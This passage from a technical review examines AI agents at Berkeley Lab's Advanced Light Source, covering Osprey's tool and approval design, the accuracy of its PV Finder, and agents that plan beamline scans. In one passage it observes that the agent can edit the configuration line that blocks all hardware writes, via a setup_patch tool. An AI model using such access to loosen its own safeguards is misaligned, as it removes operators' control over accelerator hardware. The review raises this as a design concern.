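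The team kept control of everything around the agent. Osprey now offers its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets different agents discover and call the same tools. Osprey's *MCP Servers* lists programs that read and write PVs, fetch archived data, search for signal names, run Python and search the control room's logbooks. Each facility keeps its own settings and additions in a separate profile, so it can update the shared software without rewriting them. The ALS uses its profile to run several containers side by side with different access rights.

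A site can also choose among more than ten language model providers by changing one setting. According to Du and colleagues, the platform's developers have tested it with both commercial models and a locally hosted one. Du and colleagues used a similar design for their own agents at Argonne's X-ray beamlines, and repeatedly changed models and agents without touching the code that controls the instruments. Their experience supports keeping the parts separate, though they didn't measure how much work it saved.

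The current documentation gives an example of a single write. An operator asks to raise the current in a corrector, a small magnet that steers the beam, by 0.5 amperes. A helper agent finds the PV, and the main agent reads its present value, 1.2 amperes, and proposes 1.7. The software first checks whether the site allows writes at all and whether 1.7 is within the limits for that PV. It then asks the operator to approve the new value. After approval, it makes the change and confirms the result.

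A script is far harder for an operator to judge than one signal and one number. It also doesn't go through the limits check in this example, which applies only to the tool that writes individual values. The developers write that the tool for running Python enforces its own limits, and a scan like the one of the insertion devices would depend on those.

The settings also need protection. The switch that blocks all writes is a line in the configuration file config.yml, which the agent can modify with a tool called setup_patch. Tool calls pass through checks that each site can configure, so a site could require approval for setup_patch or remove the tool. The documentation on the safety checks and tools doesn't give the approval setting for setup_patch, which a facility would want to know before relying on the switch.

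Plan-first orchestration is no longer central to Osprey. The current safety checks apply to individual tool calls and don't require a complete plan before the first call. Coding agents usually choose each call after receiving the previous result, much as in ReAct, although a user can ask for a plan first. As recently as February 2026, Berkeley Lab's news item presented plan-first orchestration as a main feature of Osprey. *Status of Osprey* (Hellert, 2026), the abstract for the May conference, still described a plan-first approach. Osprey's developers listed both planning modes on the page for that month's release but told new users to begin by starting Claude Code.

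The published experiment, including its estimate of a hundredfold gain in preparation time, is therefore evidence about an older system. The 2026 conference paper describes the insertion-device scan as one of three deployments that share "the same architecture", and the approval rule and the use of containers do carry over. But the software that planned the scan has been replaced, and the paper doesn't report repeating the experiment with the newer agent, which may well do better.

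Du and colleagues point out that the redesigned Osprey doesn't yet coordinate agents that try to control the same part of an accelerator. This hasn't caused practical problems at Argonne because the agents there can write to so little of the machine. If agents had more write access, two operators in separate sessions could each approve a reasonable change, and the two changes together could disturb the beam.

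## Finding the right signals in the control system

The Accelerator Assistant can't fetch old data, draw a plot or write a script until it has the exact names of the process variables (PVs). Its PV Finder turns an operator's words, such as "ID gap" or "beam size", into those names. All the later steps use them, so a mistake here can spoil the result even when the plan and the code are correct.

If the Assistant picks the wrong name, it graphs the wrong signal for the operator or, when writing to a setpoint, moves the wrong device. EPICS won't return an error for the mix-up in either case, because the name is valid.

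### Decades of inconsistent names

The ALS has more than 230,000 PVs, which its staff named over several decades. *From Natural Language to Control Signals* (Hellert, Agladze and colleagues, 2025) describes how names become inconsistent at large facilities. Old software often required names of a fixed length, so engineers packed the system, place and device into short codes. Later groups chose more readable names but rarely changed the old ones, because doing so could break existing programs. Magnet, vacuum and RF specialists each developed their own vocabulary. Explanations of the names ended up in configuration files, wikis and personal notes, or only in people's memories.

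*Evaluating In-Context Learning for Advanced Light Source EPICS Process Variable Prediction*, a May 2026 conference paper by Wu, De Chant and colleagues, includes both styles of name. A newcomer could guess that BRL2:Gamma:Dose:1Hour has something to do with radiation, but SR04C___SHD2___AM00 is much harder to interpret. It is the answer to the question "What's the RBV for the 2nd SHD in sector 4?", where SHD is a type of magnet and RBV is the readback value, the figure a device reports. A single wrong digit could point to a different magnet. An agent can also find the right device but return its setpoint instead of its readback.

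### The first attempt

The ALS team first let an agent query the raw PV database, which lists signal names and any descriptions that staff have added. Many facilities keep such a database. The agent could search for text patterns and filter the results. It examined what each query returned, adjusted the pattern and tried again. This was an attractive starting point because language models are already good at writing database queries and nobody had to reorganise the data.

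The method needs either names that follow consistent, readable rules or descriptions that are complete and accurate, and it works best with both. The ALS database had neither, since its naming rules differed from one subsystem to another and its descriptions were sparse and often out of date.

Suppose an operator wants the pressure at an ion pump, a device that removes gas from the vacuum pipe. In a well-kept database, the agent could search the descriptions for "ion pump pressure" and finish quickly. If the descriptions are blank, it has to guess an abbreviation. A guess that works in one part of the machine may find nothing in another, and a short one such as "IP" may match many unrelated names. The agent then has little information to help it choose among the results, so it tries another pattern.

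The agent issued many broad, overlapping queries as it tried to work out what the names meant, which Hellert and colleagues call a "shotgun" search. Each question cost about $1 and took 10 to 20 seconds. Repeated searches are expensive partly because such an agent usually sends its earlier queries and results back to the language model in every round.

A dollar and 20 seconds per search would hardly matter for a rare experiment that takes hours to prepare by hand. They matter more for routine questions, which operators may ask many times a day, and for requests that need several searches. Five searches would cost about $5 and could take more than a minute if they ran one after another.

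The team judged the tool too inefficient and not robust enough for production. Its answers were "often reasonable", but Hellert and colleagues give no figure for their accuracy. They therefore show that the replacement was cheaper and faster, but not whether it was more accurate.

### How the PV Finder works

The replacement uses the MATLAB Middle Layer (MML), a catalogue that accelerator physicists already relied on for their own scripts, instead of searching the raw database. The ALS version holds about 10,000 key PVs from six accelerator systems, including the storage ring, the transfer lines and the booster, a smaller ring that accelerates electrons before they enter the storage ring. Within each system, the catalogue groups PVs by type of device and then by field, such as the setpoint or the measured value. The old names remain at the lowest level, but the agent can find the right one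 without decoding them.

A search has five steps:

1. The software splits the question into parts. The insertion-device request, for example, contained separate searches for "ID gap" and "beam size".
2. It looks for words that indicate the accelerator system and the type of device.
3. It selects worked examples for that system from a library and adds them to the agent's instructions. Each example shows a question, the tools to use and the results. A question about position monitors in the storage ring brings up different examples from one about booster magnets.
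4. A separate agent searches the catalogue for each part of the question, and these agents run in parallel.
5. The software combines their results into one answer.

Each agent has only seven tools, which let it list the accelerator systems, the device types in a system and the fields for a device type. It can also retrieve and filter PV names and look up the index numbers that accelerator physicists use for devices. To find the horizontal beam position in sector 4, the agent might choose the storage ring, then the beam position monitors, then the horizontal position, and then filter the names by sector. It chooses from a list at each step, so it no longer has to guess abbreviations.

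None of the tools can run a free-form database query or send a command to the hardware, so the PV Finder can return a wrong name but can't move anything itself. According to the Advanced Light Source documentation, monitoring software can record each function call with its inputs and results, so developers can trace how the agent reached a wrong answer. Other AI programs can use the PV Finder through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If the service encounters an error, it returns an empty list and an error message instead of a guess.

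Searches now take seconds and cost a small fraction of what they did before. Hellert and colleagues credit the catalogue, which is plausible because it supplies the structure that the raw database lacked. However, the team also changed the tools and added the worked examples, and didn't test each change separately.

### What 93% accuracy means

Hellert and colleagues tested the PV Finder on 104 questions that they developed with 15 accelerator physicists. The questions covered all six accelerator systems and the kinds of search that come up in routine operations. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model from Anthropic, the PV Finder averaged 93% accuracy.

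The paper doesn't define "average accuracy" for this test, and the definition matters because many questions need more than one PV. For example, a request for the ion pump pressures in sector 11 has six correct names. An agent that finds five of them could be marked wrong or given most of the credit, depending on the definition.

Osprey's benchmark tool supports both approaches. The Osprey tutorial *Part 2*, on building a channel finder, explains that the tool measures precision (the share of returned names that are correct) and recall (the share of correct names that the search finds), then combines them into an F1 score. It also sorts answers into perfect matches, partial matches and failures. In a sample run of 30 questions, it counted 27 perfect matches, two partial matches and one failure. The strict score, which counts only perfect matches, is 90%, and the F1 score is about 94%. Half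 credit for each partial match, a weight in the tutorial's settings, would give 93%.

If the ALS test used strict scoring in a single run, the PV Finder's 93% score means it answered 97 questions correctly and seven incorrectly. If partial matches earned half credit, the same score could come from 90 correct answers, 13 partial matches and one wrong answer, and an operator would have to correct 14 answers instead of seven. Even with strict scoring, the 95% confidence interval for a test of 104 questions is roughly 87% to 97%, assuming the questions are a fair sample of what operators ask.

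The number of physicists involved is a strength of the test. Osprey's developers recommend interviewing at least three to five future users, because developers tend to write questions that match the database they built. They warn that a tool can score above 95% on its developers' questions and below 60% with real users. The tutorial gives no data for those figures, but the problem is plausible, since an operator may call a device by a nickname that no developer thought to include.

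It isn't clear whether the team kept the test questions separate from the worked examples in the agent's instructions. If the two overlapped, the score would be too high. The test also predates Osprey's 2026 redesign, so the current system may perform differently.

### Real names for the wrong devices

The PV Finder can return only names that exist in the catalogue, but it can still return a real name for the wrong device. That mistake is often harder to notice than an invented name, because the wrong device returns ordinary-looking numbers, while an invented name makes the script fail when EPICS finds no such signal. Wu and colleagues warn that a "confident wrong PV" can direct monitoring, alarms or control to an unintended signal.

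Hellert and colleagues don't break down the PV Finder's errors by type, although some are more serious than others. An operator may notice if the agent leaves out one of six pumps, but returning a setpoint instead of a readback could hide a fault.

The work by Wu and colleagues is the closest available substitute for an error analysis, though they tested language models alone, not the PV Finder. They collected 101 ALS questions with answers from experts. For each question, they gave a model the other 100 questions and answers as examples and asked it to supply the missing PV names. The models couldn't use tools or write out their reasoning, and an answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the right set of names.

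Claude Haiku 4.5 got 37.6% of the questions right, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, got 42.6%. In an easier version, the models also received the parts of the correct names in alphabetical order. For the magnet in sector 4, these were AM00, SHD2 and SR04C. Haiku then produced the correct set of names for 70.3% of the questions, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for 87.1%.

Haiku therefore did much better with the PV Finder's catalogue and tools than with examples alone. The two tests used different numbers of questions and perhaps different scoring, so the gap between 37.6% and 93% is only a rough measure of how much the catalogue and tools help. But the gap is large enough to suggest that they account for most of Haiku's success. An edited version of the paper by Wu and colleagues describes its results as consistent with the 90% to 97% accuracy that channel finders achieved elsewhere.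 This is misleading because the models didn't come close to that range without hints.

Wu and colleagues also measured how closely each correct name matched the model's best attempt, on a scale from 0 to 1. Haiku averaged 0.80 without hints. This score is a poor measure of safety because similar names can belong to different devices. For example, SR04C___SHD1___AM00 would score about 0.95 against SR04C___SHD2___AM00, but a script that used one in place of the other would address the wrong magnet.

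### Tasks that need several lookups

Errors add up across lookups, much as they do when Osprey selects several tools. If each lookup is right 93% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all three lookups in a task are right is:

0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 ≈ 0.80

About one task in five would then contain at least one wrong or incomplete lookup. The chance of getting every lookup right would be 86% with two lookups, the minimum for the insertion-device request, and 48% with ten.

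The 80% estimate assumes that errors are independent, but the lookups within one task may well share a cause of error. If an operator uses an unusual name for part of the ring, the agent may misunderstand it in all three searches. When errors tend to occur together, more tasks are completely correct. All three lookups would be right in 93% of tasks if errors always occurred together, and in 79% if no task had more than one error. The estimate is therefore close to the worst case for three lookups at this accuracy, although a task with unusually difficult signals could do worse.

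An operator who reviews a script may not recognise a wrong PV name. The Assistant could help by showing a plain description, a unit and the current value beside each PV. Even someone who had never learned the naming rules would then see that a "beam size" in amperes must be a mistake.

### Signals outside the catalogue

The 10,000 PVs in the catalogue are only about 4% of the total. They are probably much more useful than the average PV, because physicists chose them for their work on the accelerator. The 93% figure applies only to the systems in the catalogue, so it provides no evidence about the other 220,000 PVs.

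This limitation matters most when something breaks in an unexpected way. The useful clue may be a cooling-water temperature or a status signal that nobody needed for accelerator physics. A good search tool would then report that it couldn't find the signal, but an agent that can return only names from the catalogue might choose the closest one. The published test doesn't report results separately for questions with no correct answer in the catalogue, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

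The ALS could add more PVs, but someone would have to describe and group them correctly. Hellert and colleagues suggest using failed searches and operators' corrections to find ambiguous names and missing descriptions, which maintainers could then fix. They also propose training smaller models on the test questions. The lab would then need new questions to test them fairly, because a model can learn the answers to the questions it trained on.

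### Methods for other facilities

The best way to find a signal depends on how many signals a facility has and how well it has named them. Hellert and colleagues divide the methods into direct lookup, fixed hierarchies, interactive search and shared ontologies. The ALS and the German accelerator laboratory DESY both use interactive search, but the ALS agent explores a catalogue while the DESY agent works directly with the signal names.

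| Method | Where researchers tried it | Signals | Result | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup | UC Santa Barbara | About 300 | Over 90% on 30 questions | Up to about 1,000 signals, or a selected subset |
| Fixed hierarchy | Cosylab's test system | 1,230 | No accuracy figure | Many signals in a strict structure |
| Interactive search of names | DESY | Several accelerators | 58 of 60 questions | Many signals with consistent, descriptive names |
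| Interactive search of a catalogue | ALS | About 10,000 | 93% average on 104 questions | Inconsistent names but a well-organised catalogue |
| Shared ontology | Jefferson Lab and ALS | Small parts of each machine | No accuracy figure | Several facilities that want to share queries |

The scores don't establish a ranking. The facilities used different questions, and DESY used a different model from the other two facilities that reported results. With only 30 to 104 questions per test, chance alone could also explain the differences between the scores.

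In direct lookup, the software puts the whole list of signals and descriptions into the model's prompt. The free-electron laser at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has few enough signals for this, but many have cryptic names. Its developers gave them readable labels, such as TerminalVoltageSetPoint for TMVST. The software checks that each name in the answer exists and sends any that don't back to the model for correction. The developers also tuned the search to avoid wrong names, even if this meant missing some correct ones. A search takes 2 to 3 seconds. A larger facility can use the same method for a few hundred important signals, but a list of 10,000 would make every question slow or expensive.

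A fixed hierarchy works more like a series of menus. The model chooses a system, then a subsystem, a device and so on, and the software accepts only the options available at each level. Cosylab, a company that builds control systems, tried this on a test system with modern, consistent names. A search takes four to six model calls, whether the facility has 1,000 signals or more than 10,000. But a wrong choice near the top leads to the wrong branch, and later choices can't correct it. Osprey's tutorial reports a perfect score on 47 questions about a demonstration database, but the database's tidy names make it an easier test than an old control system.

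At DESY, each address lists the facility, device, location and property in that order. The agent first runs a quick search for similar names and checks the five best matches. If none fits, it builds the address one part at a time. The agent's 58 correct answers came from gpt-oss:120b, an OpenAI model that laboratories can run on their own computers. Hellert and colleagues write that this method wouldn't work on the raw ALS names because they aren't consistent enough.

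A shared ontology is a formal description of the types of equipment at a facility and how they relate to one another. It might define quadrupoles and correctors as kinds of magnet and link each one to its setpoint and readback. If an operator asks for the setpoints of all magnets, the software can include both types without relying on their names. The language model only has to translate the question into a formal query. Researchers used the same query for small parts of the ALS and of CEBAF, an accelerator at Jefferson Lab in Virginia, even though the two sites name their signals differently.

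Before each facility can use this method, someone must do a lot of work to match its devices and signals to the shared definitions. In the abstract of their conference talk *Bridging the Gap Between Control Systems and Natural Language*, Hellert, Sulc and colleagues (2026) call four channel-finding approaches "mature", including one based on this kind of structured knowledge. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 paper, which presents the ontology work as a demonstration of feasibility and leaves larger tests for later.

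## Scattering and spectroscopy at beamline 5.3.1

The agent at beamline 5.3.1 measures samples by choosing from operations that people have already programmed, whereas the Accelerator Assistant wrote new code to move hardware in the storage ring. *Orchestrating agentic systems at ALS beamline 5.3.1 with Osprey and Bluesky* (2026), published in the *Journal of Synchrotron Radiation*, describes the system and three tests. The team measured X-ray scattering from a thin film and X-ray absorption by five metals, then simulated how the agent would handle one request at two beamlines.

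Beamline 5.3.1 uses X-rays from a bending magnet, with energies from 2.45 to 12 thousand electronvolts (keV). A monochromator selects one energy, a six-axis stage holds the sample, and separate detectors record scattering and absorption. Researchers have long used the beamline to try things out. It began as a source of very short X-ray pulses, and *A versatile tender x-ray beamline* (Feng, 2016) describes its later use for work on X-ray optics, detectors and renewable energy. Berkeley Lab also lists it as a testbed for beamline controls. New software is probably easier to try there than at a beamline with a full schedule of visiting users.

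### From a request to the queue

Each operation on the agent's list is a capability with two parts. The first is a description of the operation's purpose, its inputs and their permitted ranges, which the language model relies on to decide when to use the operation. The second is the code that carries out the operation with the beamline's motors and detectors. The paper lists six examples.

| Capability | What the agent supplies | What the software does |
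|---|---|---|
| count | Detectors, number of readings | Takes repeated readings |
| scan | Detectors, motor, start, stop, number of steps | Moves a motor through a range and takes a reading at each position |
| automatic_gisaxs_alignment | Nothing | Lines up a flat sample with the beam |
| xray_absorption_edges | Chemical elements | Looks up the energies at which they absorb strongly |
| find_beam_center | Detector image, optional mask | Finds the centre of the beam on the image |
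| horizontal_line_cut | Image, centre, width | Extracts the intensity along a horizontal strip |

When a user describes an experiment, the agent arranges capabilities in order and fills in the inputs. It sends the measurement plans to the Bluesky Queue Server, which checks each one against the beamline's limits and runs them one at a time. Bluesky, which is Python software for running experiments, passes the commands to the hardware through EPICS, which the agent never addresses directly. *A general Bayesian algorithm for the autonomous alignment of beamlines* (Morris, Rakitin and colleagues, 2024) credits most of Bluesky's development to NSLS-II, a synchrotron in New York State.

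This makes a plan much easier to review than a script. To check a scan, the user looks at a motor, two end points and a number of steps, all of which a scientist who can't program may understand. In the control room, by contrast, the operator had to judge newly written Python.

The queue also prevents two plans from moving the same equipment at once. Du and colleagues describe the same difference at Argonne, where a Bluesky queue controls access to beamline instruments but Osprey can write setpoints on the accelerator directly. Even with a queue, if one user's plan leaves the sample in a new position, the next plan starts from there, whether or not its author expected it.

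The agent can run only operations that someone has programmed, but the "scan" operation is flexible because it accepts any permitted motor and range. Both real experiments consisted mainly of scans, one over the sample's angle and the other over the X-ray energy.

The team calls the design "agent-agnostic" because other agents could use the same capabilities, but tested it only with Osprey. The paper describes the plan-first version of Osprey, so these results, like those from the insertion-device scan, probably come from the older software.

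### Limits, lookups and approval

Motor controllers and physical stops set the outer limits on what the agent can do. EPICS and the Queue Server add limits on motor positions and X-ray energy, and the server checks that each device is available. These limits are the same whichever language model wrote the plan.

Equipment limits don't ensure that a permitted measurement makes sense. A long exposure may be within every limit and still damage a polymer film, and two pieces of equipment may collide even though each stays within its own range. The agent therefore does some checking too. If a user requests a scan without naming an element or a range, the agent asks for the missing information. If the beamline can't do what the user wants, the agent explains the problem and may suggest another measurement. These checks depend on the model's judgement, so they are a weaker protection than a motor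 limit.

The agent takes physical constants from reference data instead of the model's memory. It can query xraydb, a Python library of X-ray properties, and the Henke database, which describes how atoms scatter and absorb X-rays. The team writes that these lookups guarantee accurate values in the plans. They remove a common source of error, but the model still has to look up the right element and copy the number into the right place.

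The last check is the user's approval. The paper's abstract describes approval as a requirement, but its safety section says only that execution "can require" it. In both real experiments, the user confirmed the proposed settings before the measurement began. Another beamline adopting the software would need to find out whether this step can be switched off.

Users see the plans in Finch, a web interface that the ALS is still developing. The same screen shows detector images, the sample's position and the queue, and lets users pause or stop a measurement. Finch also has ordinary controls for moving motors and starting standard scans, which the team considers quicker than the agent for simple actions. The agent is more useful when a job has several steps or needs values that the user would have to look up.

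Finch is a set of reusable parts from which developers build an interface for each beamline. Its developers want to avoid separate programs that become hard to maintain, a problem De Leon (2025) discussed for the ALS in *Maintainable web interfaces at beamlines*. Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues (2026), also at the lab, think Finch still leaves too much work for programmers. In *Lightfall*, they point out that a scientist who wants a small change to a Finch screen has to ask a developer. Their system, also called Lightfall, includes an agent that can change the interface as well as run experiments. They are testing Lightfall at another ALS beamline, COSMIC-Scattering.

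### Scattering from a thin film

The first experiment used grazing-incidence small-angle X-ray scattering (GISAXS), a method for studying structures a few to a few hundred nanometres across in thin films. The X-ray beam skims the film at a fraction of a degree. Differences in density within the film deflect some of the X-rays by small angles, and the pattern on the detector shows the size and spacing of the structures.

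The angle of the incoming beam strongly affects the result. Below a certain critical angle, nearly all the X-rays reflect from the surface and reach only the top few nanometres. The critical angle, in radians, is approximately:

θ = √(2δ)

Here δ is the amount by which the material's refractive index falls below 1. At this experiment's energy of 3.5 keV, δ is about 0.000019 for a common polymer such as polystyrene and 0.000039 for silicon. The critical angles are therefore about 0.35° and 0.51°. Between these angles, X-rays enter a polymer film, reflect from the silicon underneath and pass through the film again, which usually strengthens the signal. Above 0.51°, more of the X-rays pass into the silicon.

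The sample also has to be aligned precisely. At an angle of 0.45°, a beam a tenth of a millimetre high spreads over about 13 millimetres of the film, so a small error in the sample's height can make much of the beam miss the film. An error of 0.1° in the tilt changes the angle by more than a fifth. At many beamlines, users correct the height and tilt by hand, a little at a time.

The user asked for a GISAXS measurement of a polymer film on silicon. The agent proposed to run the automatic alignment and then scan the angle from 0.25° to 0.55° in 31 steps, with a detector image every 0.01°. It also suggested 0.37° as a starting angle. The user confirmed these settings, and the Queue Server ran the measurement.

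The user, not the agent, judged the best angle to be about 0.45° by watching the detector images in Finch to see where the scattering stood out most clearly. According to the paper, the signal-to-noise ratio was highest there. The published figure shows one detector image and one intensity curve, so readers can't see how much worse the neighbouring angles were.

The agent's suggestion of 0.37° was reasonable because that angle is just above the critical angle of a typical polymer. But it was eight steps from the best angle, and measuring only there would have given weaker data. The proposed range was more useful because it covered the critical angles of both the polymer and the silicon. An experienced GISAXS user would probably have chosen something similar, but a newcomer might not have known where to begin.

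Much of the skill in this experiment went into the alignment routine, which the agent started but didn't design. Automated alignment at the beamline predates the agent. Morris, Rakitin and colleagues had already used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial from the results of earlier ones, to align X-ray optics. The agent let users run such routines by making an ordinary request.

After the scan, the user asked the agent to find the beam centre and make a horizontal line cut. The agent fetched the images from Tiled, the server that stores the beamline's data. It then ran two more capabilities to produce a graph of intensity against q, a measure of scattering angle that doesn't depend on the X-ray energy. GISAXS users make such graphs routinely, and here the user didn't have to write code or know where the files were.

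The team says the method reduces manual tuning, but didn't time the GISAXS measurement against a person doing the same work. The team also measured only one kind of film, which is a fairly easy case. A rough or curved sample would be harder for the routine to align, and a film with several layers would have more than one critical angle.

### Absorption at five edges

The second experiment used X-ray absorption near-edge structure (XANES) spectroscopy. An atom absorbs X-rays much more strongly once they have enough energy to knock out one of its inner electrons. On a graph of absorption against energy, this appears as a steep rise called an edge. The edge for the innermost electrons, called the K-edge, occurs at a different energy for each element.

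The exact position and shape of the edge depend on the atom's surroundings. The Canadian Light Source's *BioXAS-SIDE SOP*, a beamline manual, explains that XANES gives information on an element's oxidation state, which is roughly the number of electrons it has lost to its neighbours. For example, researchers can track the oxidation state of manganese or nickel as a battery charges.

A sample with several metals needs a separate scan for each one. Someone has to look up each edge, work out where to start and stop, and enter the numbers without mixing them up. The user asked the agent for scans of manganese, cobalt, nickel, copper and zinc, with 61 points across a range of 30 electronvolts (eV) on either side of each edge. With the standard edge energies, the scans look like this:

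| Element | K-edge | Scan range |
|---|---|---|
| Manganese (Mn) | 6,539 eV | 6,509 to 6,569 eV |
| Cobalt (Co) | 7,709 eV | 7,679 to 7,739 eV |
| Nickel (Ni) | 8,333 eV | 8,303 to 8,363 eV |
| Copper (Cu) | 8,979 eV | 8,949 to 9,009 eV |
| Zinc (Zn) | 9,659 eV | 9,629 to 9,689 eV |

The agent retrieved the energies with one capability and prepared five scans with another. The scans had a point every 1 eV, with 305 points in total. After the user approved the plan, the beamline measured the X-rays that the atoms gave off as they refilled their inner shells, a signal that rises with absorption. All five edges appeared at the expected energies.

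The spectra are a better check on the agent than the absence of hysteresis in the insertion-device scan. If the agent had used zinc's energy for copper, the copper edge would have been missing from the graph. The spectra therefore show that the agent chose the right energies and that the hardware reached them.

They don't show that the settings were good enough for a chemical study. An edge may move by only an electronvolt or two when the oxidation state changes, so researchers usually take points closer together near the edge and measure further below and above it to establish a baseline. The team didn't try to determine an oxidation state, and the user had chosen the range and the number of points.

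The paper also describes how the agent handles a request that contradicts itself, such as a manganese XANES scan at 25 keV, almost four times the energy of the manganese edge. The agent finds the correct edge energy of about 6,539 eV, proposes a scan around it, and runs that scan only after the user confirms.

The Queue Server should have rejected 25 keV anyway, because the beamline stops at 12 keV. The agent's check would matter more if a user asked for manganese at 7,709 eV, which is the cobalt edge. The beamline can reach that energy, so no hardware limit would stop the scan. Only the user would know whether the number or the metal was wrong, so it is important that the agent proposes a correction instead of silently making it. The paper gives the manganese example but does not say how many faulty requests the team tried or how many the agent caught.

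### Four minutes or one

The team compared the agent with an experienced user who prepared the same five scans using Bluesky commands. The user took about 4 minutes to look up the edges, choose the settings and write the plans. Preparation took about 1 minute with the agent. The measurements took the same time in both cases because the beamline ran equivalent scans.

The saving is far smaller than the hundredfold gain estimated for the control room, but it is better supported because someone did this job by hand. The job was also easier to begin with, since a beamline user with Bluesky already has a scan command and needs only the right numbers for it.

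Three minutes may matter little next to the measurement. If each of the 305 points took 2 seconds, the scans would last about 10 minutes, and the agent would cut the whole job from 14 minutes to 11. At 10 seconds a point, it would cut the job from 55 minutes to 52. (The paper doesn't give the acquisition time, so both cases are illustrations.)

The time saved may not grow with the number of samples either. Saving three minutes on each of 60 samples would add up to three hours, but an experienced user who wanted the same five edges every time would write the plans once and repeat them. The agent would save more time if each sample contained different elements.

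One comparison with one user also can't show how much the times vary. More importantly, the team presents the agent mainly as helping new and occasional users, but timed an expert. A newcomer who doesn't know Bluesky might need an hour or a colleague's help to prepare these scans, and then the agent would save much more than 3 minutes. A trial with first-time users would test this.

### Models and tokens

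The agent's software ran on a Linux workstation with eight processor cores and no special hardware for AI. It connected to external language models through Berkeley Lab's CBorg gateway. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 planned the experiments, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did the remaining language-model work. Beamline control stayed on the local network.

The team measured use in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The agent used about 75,000 input tokens and 3,600 output tokens in one cycle of aligning a sample, running a XANES measurement and retrieving the data. The input is larger because each call typically repeats earlier material, as in the searches for signal names.

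For a visit with 60 samples, the team projected 4.5 to 5.9 million input tokens and 0.21 to 0.27 million output tokens. The lower input figure is 60 times the figure for one cycle. The higher one is about 30% more, depending on how the software manages its sessions. One likely reason is that each new request in a long conversation includes more history. At illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the whole visit would cost between $17 and $22, so cost is unlikely to decide whether a beamline adopts the agent.

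The supporting information explains how the team counted tokens, how much the counts varied and how the ways of managing sessions compare. Its published summary does not cover how often the agent succeeded. The paper reports no success rate, repeated trials or failed plans, so its two real experiments show that the agent can do this work but not how reliably. The team has published its source code, which would help another group test the agent's reliability.

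### One request at two simulated beamlines

A scientist who moves to another beamline usually has to learn new motor names, units and software. The team argues that capabilities can hide these differences. For example, a request to move a sample up by 1 millimetre would mean the same thing at every beamline, and each beamline's code would translate it for the local motor.

To test the idea, the team simulated two beamlines and gave the agent the same scientific goal at both. It modelled beamline A on 5.3.1 and beamline B on another ALS beamline, 7.3.3. The user wanted to study structures between 250 and 500 ångströms (Å) in size, or 25 to 50 nanometres. The agent first had to convert these sizes, d, into values of q:

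q = 2π/d

For 500 Å, this gives 2π/500 ≈ 0.013 Å⁻¹, and for 250 Å it gives 2π/250 ≈ 0.025 Å⁻¹. Smaller structures have larger values of q because they scatter X-rays through larger angles.

The beamline must then be able to record that range. At small angles, structures of size d scatter X-rays to a distance of about L × λ/d from the centre of the detector, where L is the distance from sample to detector and λ is the X-ray wavelength. X-rays scattered too close to the centre are blocked by the beamstop, a piece of metal that protects the detector from the direct beam, and those scattered too far out miss the detector.

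| | Beamline A | Beamline B |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray energy | 6 keV, from a range of 5 to 12 keV | 10 keV, fixed |
| Wavelength | 2.07 Å | 1.24 Å |
| Distance to detector | 1.5 metres, the longest available | 3.0 metres, fixed |
| Signal from 500 Å structures | 6.2 mm from the centre | 7.4 mm from the centre |
| Signal from 250 Å structures | 12.4 mm from the centre | 14.9 mm from the centre |

The agent chose the energy and distance for beamline A. Beamline B's settings were fixed, so the agent checked that they covered the range and went on to alignment and measurement. The positions in the last two rows, calculated from the formula, show that both answers are sensible. At 5 keV, beamline A would have matched beamline B exactly and moved the signal further from the beamstop. The paper doesn't give the agent's reason for choosing 6 keV, but air and windows absorb fewer X-rays at the higher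 energy, so either choice could be right.

The team also describes a request for a scan across the copper edge, at 8,979 eV. Beamline A can change its energy, so the agent prepared the scan. Beamline B is fixed at 10 keV and can't run it, so the agent explained the problem and asked what the user wanted to do instead.

These results show that the agent can adapt a plan to a written description of a beamline, but not that the plan would work on the real instrument, because no X-rays reached a sample and no motor moved. For example, if a real motor counts downward as positive and the programmer who wrote the local code overlooked this, "up by 1 millimetre" would lower the sample, and a simulation with the same oversight would report success. Simulation is still a sensible first step. Corrao, Maffettone and colleagues (2025), who used AI agents to coordinate several beamlines at NSLS-II, argue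 in *A modular framework for collaborative human-AI, multi-modal and multi-beamline synchrotron experiments* that developers need simulated systems to test both agents and experiments.

To move the agent to a new beamline, staff also have to define the motors, detectors and limits and adapt the code behind each capability. The test didn't measure this work. It also assumed that both beamlines used Bluesky, but Pandolfi and colleagues write that most ALS beamlines take data with software built on LabVIEW, a commercial programming system. Staff at those beamlines would have to add Bluesky or write a different connection for the agent. *Agentic AI for User Facilities*, a workshop report by Hellert, Abramov and colleagues (2026), had listed portability as an unsolved problem, and it will remain unsolved until the agent runs the same request on two real beamlines.

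### Searching stored data

Berkeley Lab researchers have also built agents that search old measurements but don't control an instrument. Alexander Hexemer of the lab presented them on 22 September 2026 at NOBUGS, a conference on software for X-ray and neutron facilities.

*Agentic AI for Large Dataset Exploration and Knowledge Discovery at Synchrotron Facilities* (Hexemer, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes several specialised agents that share the work of browsing data in Tiled, retrieving measurements and the notes stored with them, running analyses and combining the results. A user can ask a question in ordinary English instead of writing a script. Tiled suits this work because it lets software search by details such as date or proposal number and fetch only part of a large dataset.

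Other agents in the system search scientific papers and build a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts that might connect a feature in a scattering pattern with how someone prepared the material. A researcher could then ask which past samples resemble a new one and what other groups have found about similar materials.

The team tried the system on small-angle scattering data from the ALS, including GISAXS. According to the abstract, the agents identified trends, flagged unusual scans and found datasets worth a closer look. NOBUGS's 2026 timetable for the *AI/ML Applications* session lists the talk as 15 minutes long.

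The only public evidence is that abstract, which doesn't give the number of datasets, an error rate or a comparison with a person. The agents can't damage anything, but their accuracy still matters because they could waste a scientist's time by flagging too many normal scans, or miss a trend without anyone noticing. The team could measure both kinds of error by adding known faults to old scans and counting how many faults the agents find and how many good scans they flag. Hexemer and colleagues say that facilities still have to settle questions of trust, reproducibility and human oversight.

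## Osprey at other accelerators

Osprey began as one researcher's prototype at the ALS. According to Berkeley Lab, it was running at eight US accelerator facilities by August 2026. It spread through the Multi-Office particle Accelerator Team (MOAT), a project that Berkeley Lab leads and the US Department of Energy funds.

### From one control room to 16 institutions

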